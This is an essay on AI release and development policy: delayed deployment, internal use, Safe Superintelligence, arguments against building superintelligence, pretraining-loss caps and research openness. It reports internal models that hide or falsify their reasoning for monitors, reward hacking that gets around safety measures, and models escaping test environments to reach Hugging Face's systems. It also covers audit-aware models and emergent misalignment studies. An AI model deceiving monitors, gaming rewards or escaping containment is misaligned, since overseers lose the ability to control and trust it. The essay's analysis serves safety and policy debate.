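The post acknowledges that delay has benefits, especially in preventing misuse. Over weeks or months, keeping a dangerous model from criminals probably reduces the risk. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because gradual public releases show people the dangers and let more defenders prepare. Over longer periods, the post argues, delay would probably do more harm than good, since the worst weapons may come from technologies that future superintelligent systems invent. Specific defences built today would then matter less than how well society had handled the arrival of AI in general.

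The value of withholding a model also depends on the type of misuse. Biological weapons are probably harder to defend against than hackers. But a developer can have a public model refuse dangerous questions about biology without hurting many defenders, while refusing questions about hacking would hurt far more of them. Withholding a model may therefore be more useful against hacking than against biological weapons, even though biological weapons are the more frightening risk.

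If misuse were the only concern, the best policy might be to keep a wide gap permanently, so that defenders always had better models than attackers. The author finds this option fragile because it would cost the companies a lot of money and require them all to stay disciplined for years. If one of them gave up, the public would suddenly face a large jump in ability instead of the small steps it could have adapted to.

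The author thinks helping rivals is plausibly the biggest disadvantage of early release, because it brings powerful AI sooner and leaves the leading company less time for safety work. Safeguards that block frontier AI research might limit this, and Anthropic has begun to try them. The author guesses that the benefits of release are still larger, but doesn't estimate the benefits or the harms.

The post tentatively concludes that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, the author goes further, suggesting that companies release them publicly before using them for internal research, the reverse of the usual order. One objection is that a company learns about a model's alignment by using it. The author grants that this has some force but would rather companies learn in lower-stakes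 settings than in the research that produces the next model.

The author also thinks that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But the reason for a short delay was the risk of ordinary criminal hacking, which can do serious damage without causing a global catastrophe. That reason still holds, as long as the company does not use those months to race ahead internally.

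Delaying release could also help indirectly, if it gets a company or government used to slowing down and leads it to delay internal use as well. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this very possible, but asks people who are counting on it to admit that they are, at least to themselves. One reason for doubt is that everyone can see whether a company has released a model, while few people can see how it uses one internally, so public pressure will tend to focus on the release.

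### Will companies keep their best models?

The gap matters most if companies keep their best research models for themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere about this in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, 20% expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 17 of all 25, for those who expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

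The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a public model would help competitors. Participants in 10 interviews mentioned limited computing power. A company can use its chips to serve customers or to run its own AI researchers, and one participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that rate, selling access to the model would be a poor use of the chips.

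Companies also have financial reasons to release their models. Participants in ten interviews pointed out that companies need revenue and have to keep investors happy. A startup founder thought people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because holding a model back is expensive when a company has to raise another $20 billion every year. Others expected companies to sell weaker versions and keep the full model to themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI were doing something close to this by late 2026, partly for safety reasons.

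Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample was small and far from random. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons on each side than of how many researchers hold each view. Internal use before release was already normal. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and had finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before the public could use it.

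### Doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By November 2026, the question had become urgent for the companies' own staff. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the newest models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

They gave two technical reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Monitoring has also become harder. Researchers used to rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors.

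Some staff think these problems can be fixed. Others want to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, and a third group would stop training new ones altogether. Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and some feared the executives would put profits first.

Restricting a model to internal use makes little sense if the company can't reliably contain it in its own tests, because the containment problem arose inside the company. The restriction does remove the risk from customers, and it would be a sensible temporary measure for a model whose only danger was misuse. But a model can harm outsiders who have no access to it, as unreleased OpenAI models did when they compromised Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

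Anthropic's spokesperson made much the same point in reply, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

These accounts deserve some caution. The sources are anonymous, they make up a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Outsiders can't tell from the article how many of the sources' colleagues agree with them or how the tests worked.

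### What companies could disclose about internal use

Better information would help settle such questions. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models' capabilities, how they use the models, what safeguards they apply and who is in charge. The proposal also covers models that are on sale if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research, because these can do damage inside the company too.

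Some of the proposed figures are directly relevant to the two-step argument. For example, a company would report how long its agents work without human direction and what share of changes to its training systems human experts review. If experts review nearly all changes, it will be harder for a misaligned model to shape its successor. If they review very few, outsiders have reason to worry even when the company's public models behave well.

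Companies would also say whether they had tried to make a model fool its monitors. Outside testers can help. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. A test of whether the model was fit for customers could not have revealed them.

Disclosure also carries risks. A company that reveals a large shift of computing power to internal research may push its rivals to do the same, and a detailed description of the monitors could help a misaligned model avoid them. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details confidentially to regulators or trusted auditors. They also suggest that companies report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The scores would show the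 public roughly how far internal models are ahead of released ones, but reporting them would not narrow that gap.

### Safe Superintelligence and the plan to release nothing

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) planned to release no models to the public until it had built a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two colleagues in June 2024. In its founding statement, SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would "not do anything else up until then", as GZERO Media reported.

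The plan has attractions. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs, while SSI could focus on research and come out only when it was ready. If a company has no products, criminals also can't misuse them and rivals can't copy them.

Even if a model stays inside the company, somebody could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, and it might be misaligned. The public would also face a superintelligence without having seen any of the company's earlier work. Patel objected that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them and fixed the failures they noticed. The comparison is limited because engineers can repair a plane's design after a crash, but it may be impossible to correct a superintelligence after its first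 serious failure. That is a reason to let people find failures in weaker systems first, which SSI's original plan would prevent.

Sutskever had already moved some way towards this view. He answered "Maybe" when asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. He told Patel that even under that plan he would release the system gradually, and that the only question was what to release first. He also said he now placed more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", because people find powerful AI very hard to imagine and reading an essay about it can't compare with seeing what it does. He hedged about whether this would change SSI's plans.

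According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, but had released no model, product or paper by late November. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one investor expected a launch within days, and that some investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. No launch followed. SSI may have escaped competition for customers, but it still depends on investors, and outsiders cannot check whether its safety work is keeping up with its models.

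### Which choice reduces which risk

The table compares four choices a developer can make about a new model. Each column shows the effect of changing one choice while keeping the others the same, and the entries are judgements about the likely direction of that effect. Delaying training has an uncertain effect on the concentration of power, because a less careful rival may take the lead unless it waits too. Disclosure can slightly raise the risk of theft, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they haven't heard of.

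| Risk | Delay training | Train, but delay internal use | Use internally, but delay public release | Disclose more about internal models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of the weights | Lower | Little change | Little change | Slightly higher |
| Misuse by insiders | Lower | Lower | Little change | Slightly lower |
| A misaligned model shapes its successors | Lower | Lower | Little change | Slightly lower |
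| Misuse by the public | Lower | Little change | Lower, at least for a while | Little change |
| Rivals copy the model or use it for research | Lower | Little change | Lower | Slightly higher, if methods leak |
| Power concentrates in the company | Uncertain | Lower | Higher | Slightly lower |
| Society is unprepared | Lower | Lower | Higher | Lower |

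## Is the only safe course not to build superintelligence?

A company that never trains a dangerous model doesn't have to guard that model's weights or monitor agents built on it. Some researchers think the only safe course is not to build superintelligence at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, made the best-known case for this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, but only for superintelligence built with something like today's methods and understanding.

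### The argument

Their case against building superintelligence rests on four premises:

1. Developers cannot verify the aims of a system that is much smarter than they are.
2. Such a system could defeat any containment its developers had built.
3. Nobody could repair the first failure, because the people who would do the repairs would be dead or powerless.
4. Trials on weaker systems do not settle how a superintelligence would behave.

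If all four premises are true, anyone who builds a superintelligence is risking everyone's lives on a system whose aims nobody can check. So nobody should build one until at least one premise stops being true.

The premises don't show that the system's aims would be bad, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately. Developers don't write aims into a model but train it by adjusting its weights until its behaviour scores well, and many different aims could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with almost any unintended aim would have a use for the energy and materials that people need to live.

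A reader can doubt this last part and still accept the conclusion. Most people would refuse the risk even if there were only a one in ten chance that the aims were bad. The case for not building superintelligence therefore needs much less certainty than the book's title expresses.

On these premises, withholding the finished system from the public achieves little. That protects against misuse by customers, but the danger in this argument comes from the system itself. It could act against its developers as soon as they run it, and they have to run it during training, because in reinforcement learning a model learns by acting. A company that locked the weights away after training would already have taken most of the risk. Developing superintelligence privately, as Safe Superintelligence planned, fails for the same reason.

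### Can developers check a model's aims?

Anthropic has some evidence that alignment gets easier as models get smarter. It runs automated audits for misaligned behaviour, and 凤凰网 reports the scores Kaplan published for four models that went through the same later stages of training. Lower scores are better. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, at 2.67. Kaplan attributes this to more intelligent models generalising better from their alignment training. If the trend continued, a superintelligence might behave better than any of these models.

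Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test can behave better than it otherwise would.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose auditors start out thinking there is an even chance that a model has bad aims. A model with good aims passes their audit 99% of the time, and a model with bad aims that can't recognise the audit passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the aims are bad falls to

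(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 9%.

Now suppose a model with bad aims usually recognises the audit and so passes 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 49%, so the auditors have learned almost nothing.

Researchers at the companies expect this problem to get worse. Pachocki predicts that the next large improvements will further weaken today's main auditing methods and make models more aware of when they are being tested. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their developers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

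Research that looks inside a model, instead of relying on its behaviour, is probably the best hope of overturning the first premise. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts such research among the things that decide whether people lose control of AI, along with careful training and developers' willingness to hold a model back. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because builders can change the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that choices matter, but they think nobody yet knows enough to make the odds acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts the optimistic view more than he argues for it. The premise describes current methods fairly well, but a breakthrough in reading models' internal workings could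 make it false.

### Could a superintelligence get out and take over?

The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems were far less capable than a superintelligence. A much smarter system could probably escape at least as easily, unless containment improved faster than the models did.

Using AI systems to monitor other AI systems can improve containment. Kaplan thinks the monitors can grow stronger along with the models they watch. But somebody has to check the aims of a strong monitor, and a weaker monitor that people trust may miss what a smarter model is doing. Monitoring can make an escape less likely, but it doesn't make containment safe to rely on.

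A more basic objection is that escaping from a computer does not give a system power over the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that advanced AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They describe the view that superintelligence would remove these bottlenecks by itself as technological determinism. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

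Their view grew out of the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which two of the three compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it like a separate species. If AI is this kind of technology, a ban on building the strongest systems would give up large benefits to prevent something unlikely. Kapoor and colleagues would spread the effort over many defences, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of them. Examples would be fast software updates and hospitals that can work without their computers.

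But bottlenecks mostly slow down uses that need somebody's permission. A hospital may take years to adopt a new AI tool because doctors, lawyers and regulators all have to agree. A system that steals money or breaks into computers doesn't have to wait for their agreement, and it could get physical work done by paying or deceiving people. Slow institutions also hold back the defence, as when open-source maintainers could patch only a fraction of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

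Kapoor and colleagues therefore make a stronger case about how quickly AI will change the economy than about how much harm a hostile superintelligence could do. Resilience is worth having whichever view is right, because it also protects against criminals and ordinary accidents. But people can only prepare for attacks they can imagine, and a system that far surpasses them in almost every field could probably think of others. Much of the disagreement is about whether such a system will exist in the foreseeable future.

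### Would weaker systems give enough warning?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can't reach after launch. They can test the parts on the ground as much as they like, but if something goes wrong in flight, it may be too late to fix it.

AI companies seem to be in a better position than this, because they build new models every few months, each somewhat stronger than the last. When one misbehaves, they can study it and change how they train the next. No one died in the failures of 2026, but they greatly weakened the belief that models would stay where their developers put them. If the steps are small enough, developers might never face a system wholly unlike the one they have just tested.

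The reply is that at some point a system becomes able to take over, and every trial before then involves systems that could not have succeeded. A model with bad aims has good reason to behave well while it has no prospect of success, so developers would see the same conduct from it as from a model with good aims until it was able to take over.

By one measure, the steps from one model to the next have also been getting larger, which makes each model a worse guide to the one after it. Cotra and Denain fitted a line to OpenAI's pretraining loss that falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

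This reply is somewhat too strong if it means that trials are worthless. Not every model with bad aims would be patient. The models that escaped in 2026 misbehaved long before they could have taken over anything, and their failures were useful evidence about what current training produces. Developers can therefore learn from bad behaviour in a trial that a training method is dangerous, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence that the method is safe.

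*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) makes a common complaint about the argument. It calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" and criticises people who think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. That criticism would be fair if no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares, but some could. Researchers could secretly train bad aims into a series of increasingly capable models and ask a separate team to find them by examining the models' internal workings. If the team succeeded nearly every time, even with models that were trying to hide their aims, the result would seriously weaken the argument.

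### If others will build it anyway

Even someone who accepts all four premises may think that holding back is pointless, because another company or country will build the system instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers. He also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so in his view a long delay would mean many preventable deaths.

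Some illustrative numbers show when this objection works. Company A could build a superintelligence with a 20% chance of disaster. If A abstains and a less careful rival with a 30% risk takes its place, A's restraint raises the risk by ten percentage points. If the rival is more careful, with a 10% risk, A's restraint lowers the risk by the same amount. A can't be sure which kind of rival it has, and it has an obvious interest in believing that it is the more careful of the two.

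The comparison assumes that only one of them builds. But A's success would not automatically stop the rival. If A and the less careful rival both build, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44%.

If A abstained, the risk would then fall from 44% to 30%. So the objection justifies A's project only if A would use its superintelligence to stop the rival's or to protect everyone from it. Few people would want a private company to stop a rival on its own authority.

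Now suppose that all developers agree not to build a superintelligence for ten years, and inspectors check that they keep their word. There is a 10% chance that somebody runs a secret project that the inspectors miss. The project is rushed, so it has a 40% chance of disaster, which adds 4% to the total. If there was no secret project, A builds its system when the ten years are over. Suppose safety research has cut A's risk to 5% by then. The total is

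0.04 + (0.90 × 0.05) = 8.5%.

If safety research has achieved nothing, A's risk is still 20%, and the total is 0.04 + (0.90 × 0.20) = 22%.

| What happens | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| A builds, and nobody else does | 20% |
| A abstains and a less careful rival builds | 30% |
| A abstains and a more careful rival builds | 10% |
| A and the less careful rival both build | 44% |
| All abstain for ten years, and safety research goes well | 8.5% |
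| All abstain for ten years, and safety research achieves nothing | 22% |

An agreement that produces no safety research is slightly worse in the end than letting A build superintelligence alone immediately, although it gives everyone ten more years first. Most of the benefit of an agreement comes from what researchers learn during the delay. Supporters of a ban therefore need a plan for using that time, and the possibility that somebody might cheat is not enough reason to reject a ban.

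The claim that a careful company should build before a careless one depends on care making a large difference to the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the risk close to 100% for every company. If A's risk in the example were 95% and the rival's 98%, A's care would lower the risk by only three percentage points, and it would hardly matter who went first.

Companies can stop for a while, as OpenAI did when it paused its most advanced training for eleven days in September 2026. Verifying that all of them have stopped is much harder. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor large collections of AI chips. They would also outlaw publishing research that makes AI training more efficient, so their proposal conflicts directly with openness about methods.

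Efficient training methods make chip monitoring less effective. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 凤凰网's report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that number as the threshold for a frontier model. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding it. But companies still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so inspectors might do better to monitor a company's total computing power than the size of each training run.

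### Bans, pauses and speed limits

The shortest proposal is a statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers will do so safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed it.

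The first condition fits the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares well, because such a consensus would mean that scientists had found a way to check a system's aims or contain it. The second goes beyond their argument, because the signatories think a few companies should not decide for everyone else whether to build a superintelligence, even a safe one. The statement leaves open how to measure either condition and who would enforce the ban.

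In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. A ban on precursors makes sense if trials can't show which system will be the first dangerous one, since the law then has to stop developers well before they reach it. But the earlier the law stops them, the more systems it bans that would have been useful. The magazine Reason made this complaint in November 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. That month, Casar named as a priority for the next Congress a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

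Amodei wants to slow AI development but opposes a general pause. His November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and the security of its weights.

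A wait of this length would have been a serious constraint in 2026. Anthropic's charts include new internal models in August, September and November. If the September model had counted as "much stronger", a 60 to 90 day wait would have kept it out of research until November or December, when its successor already existed. Unlike a delay in public release, the rule would therefore slow the cycle in which each model shapes the next. But it might not make the next model safe, because evaluators may have no reliable way to check a model's aims, even with up to three months to study it.

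Critics also question who is making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Amodei's plan goes beyond self-regulation, because it gives the government power to block training. Still, a leading company would have reason to like rules that make it harder for others to catch up, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

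OpenAI's proposal, from its chief scientist, Pachocki, is a set of common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Each limit would hold until developers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he considers this urgent partly because he thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and these could outpace progress in safety. He did not propose where the first limit should be or when it should start, as Stanciuc noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

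### What exactly must nobody build?

Nobody can test whether a model is a superintelligence before training it, so any ban or limit needs a threshold that developers can measure before they cross it. Pachocki suggests perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss.

To calculate the loss, a developer gives the model text it has not seen and checks the probability *p* it assigned to each next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of −ln *p* across all tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

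OpenAI's figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.732 for the unreleased model of November 2026. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability its models typically assigned to the right token rose from about 37% to 48%. With that seemingly modest gain, the models went from holding a fluent conversation to solving open problems in mathematics.

Loss is attractive as a limit because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and stays informative for longer than tests that models eventually master. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which could give them warning about a model before they have let it act much. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to that range in about two and a half to four months. This is a rough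 extrapolation from less than a year of fast progress, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurements may have distorted the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that they did, but adds that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

Pachocki also says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the curve. A developer could therefore know exactly how far it was from a limit without knowing which abilities would appear beyond it, which is a reason to set the limit early.

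### Comparing two companies

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own data and in their own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves. Anthropic's published losses are much lower than OpenAI's, at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the internal model of November, but the difference does not mean that Anthropic is three times ahead.

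Part of the problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in four. The first model treats the word as a single token, so its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half. Its average loss per token is ln 2, or about 0.69, although it is no better at predicting the word. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A naive common limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic much sooner.

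Companies can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. OpenAI staff quickly replied that an adjustment would not be difficult. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think the difference in data is also fixable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they suggest that a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of text for testing every company's models. They are more worried about what the measure leaves out.

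### Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Ifeng (凤凰网) lists figures from Kaplan's essay that show this clearly, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
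| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

An agreement never to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Over longer periods, lower loss does go with greater capability, as the last row of the table suggests. But a limit would apply to individual models, and loss can rank those in the wrong order.

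In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Among open-weight models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap would at most cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov was far from sure that they do, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

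Kaplan worries most about that shift of effort. Under a cap, a company would have reason to train a smaller model much harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards. If one rewards the wrong thing, intense training can amplify the mistake and teach the model to chase scores. Kaplan linked some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments of this kind. On this view, a cap on pretraining could produce models that are slightly less capable but more misaligned.

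OpenAI has contrary evidence. As loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepted this and acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He still judged it more dangerous to cap pretraining but not reinforcement learning. The evidence for this ranking is thin because it rests partly on the same four audit scores.

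A cap would also be easy to cheat. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a company could make its measured loss worse without losing sales. Larsen and colleagues give the absurd example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to every token containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones or struggle to tell cheating from an honest change in training methods. Making a model look worse on an index of useful abilities is harder, because the company has to sell a worse product or lie about it.

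A company that obeys the cap can also keep discovering better training methods without using them, so capabilities can jump when somebody lifts the cap, breaks it or steals the methods. Larsen and colleagues accept this problem but still think the cap would be better than nothing, because it would buy time and set a standard that companies could improve. They would like it much more if it also restricted research on new training methods. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a cap on pretraining comes too late to prevent the most important step.

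Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and the share of AI research that AI does without humans. Lorica (2026) similarly argued in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as a model's performance. These measurements are closer to what people fear than loss is, but several depend on tests that a clever model could recognise.

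Even a perfectly measured limit needs a rule for when to lift it. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, replied that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If so, companies that applied Pachocki's limit honestly might have to stay within it for years, which in practice would be little different from the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want.

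## Why should AI research and its findings be public?

Companies can agree on common limits only if they trust one another's measurements, so even people who want AI development to stop have a reason to want some findings published. Broader reasons for openness support publishing different things.

### What publication is good for

Publishing AI research lets outsiders catch developers' mistakes. If a company overestimates how well its model writes software, disappointed customers soon complain, but it may not find out that it has overestimated its safeguards until they fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argued that developers can therefore fool themselves about safety more easily than about capabilities, and that outside researchers may correct this bias. To do so, those researchers need the prompts, the scoring code and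 the number of attempts behind a published score, so that they can rerun the test or see why it was too easy.

Private checks can also catch mistakes. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, and that the testers found universal jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities. The companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. Private testing is probably the better method for weaknesses that criminals could exploit. But a company chooses its private testers, so it leaves out anyone it hasn't thought to invite.

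Safety methods are worth sharing even with competitors. If a rival's model escapes and attacks a hospital, the harm extends beyond the rival's customers, so a company gains little safety by keeping a good monitoring technique to itself. Bostrom adds that outsiders may be more willing than insiders to work on safety, because everyone benefits from it, while insiders have commercial reasons to make the model more capable.

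The public also has a claim to know about risks companies impose on it. METR objected that developers who build models in secret endanger people without their knowledge or consent, and said independent experts should scrutinise the precautions. This argument supports publishing risk assessments, incident reports, safety policies and the names of those who can stop a launch. It doesn't require publishing training methods, because people can understand the risks and the company's precautions without them.

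In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, in Fortune). They had grounds to complain because Google had publicly promised such reports. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure in general creates a record that people can compare with a company's later claims and conduct.

Finally, publication can keep knowledge and power from concentrating in a few companies. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create general AI and determine its values. This is the main argument for publishing training methods, but it is weaker than it looks because a method is of little use for building frontier models without a great many chips. Bostrom notes that computing power and data determine who is ahead when everyone has the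 same algorithms. Publishing methods would therefore move power from the company with the best ideas to whoever owns the most computers, possibly a government or a larger company. Universities would understand the technology better but still couldn't build frontier models.

### A finding that other people could use

Research on a problem called emergent misalignment is a good example of what publication can do. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues, a group from outside the large AI companies, published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code.

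On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers also trained a version on the same flawed code, but with requests for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That version did not become misaligned in this way, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. It also seemed to matter that the assistant was apparently deceiving the user.

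They released their data, and other groups quickly started work. That June, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that the flawed code made an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters give misaligned answers only about 6% of the time, and that a third of all its answers were incoherent. When the team replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, up to 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared in three families of models, and even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. This showed that the effect was not limited to GPT-4o or to computer code, and it gave researchers without much money a way to study it.

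OpenAI also followed up the finding in June. Its researchers found patterns inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and controlled much of the misalignment. Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour. So OpenAI learned of a problem with its own model from outsiders, and four months later it published a possible remedy that its rivals could use.

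This case is favourable because OpenAI sold access to GPT-4o and let customers fine-tune it, which allowed Betley and colleagues to run the experiment. They could not have discovered the same problem in a model that OpenAI kept to itself.

### Bostrom's analysis

When Bostrom wrote his paper, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI research at conferences, and OpenAI had recently made openness part of its name. He asked whether more openness would be good for the world, and his answer depended on the time frame.

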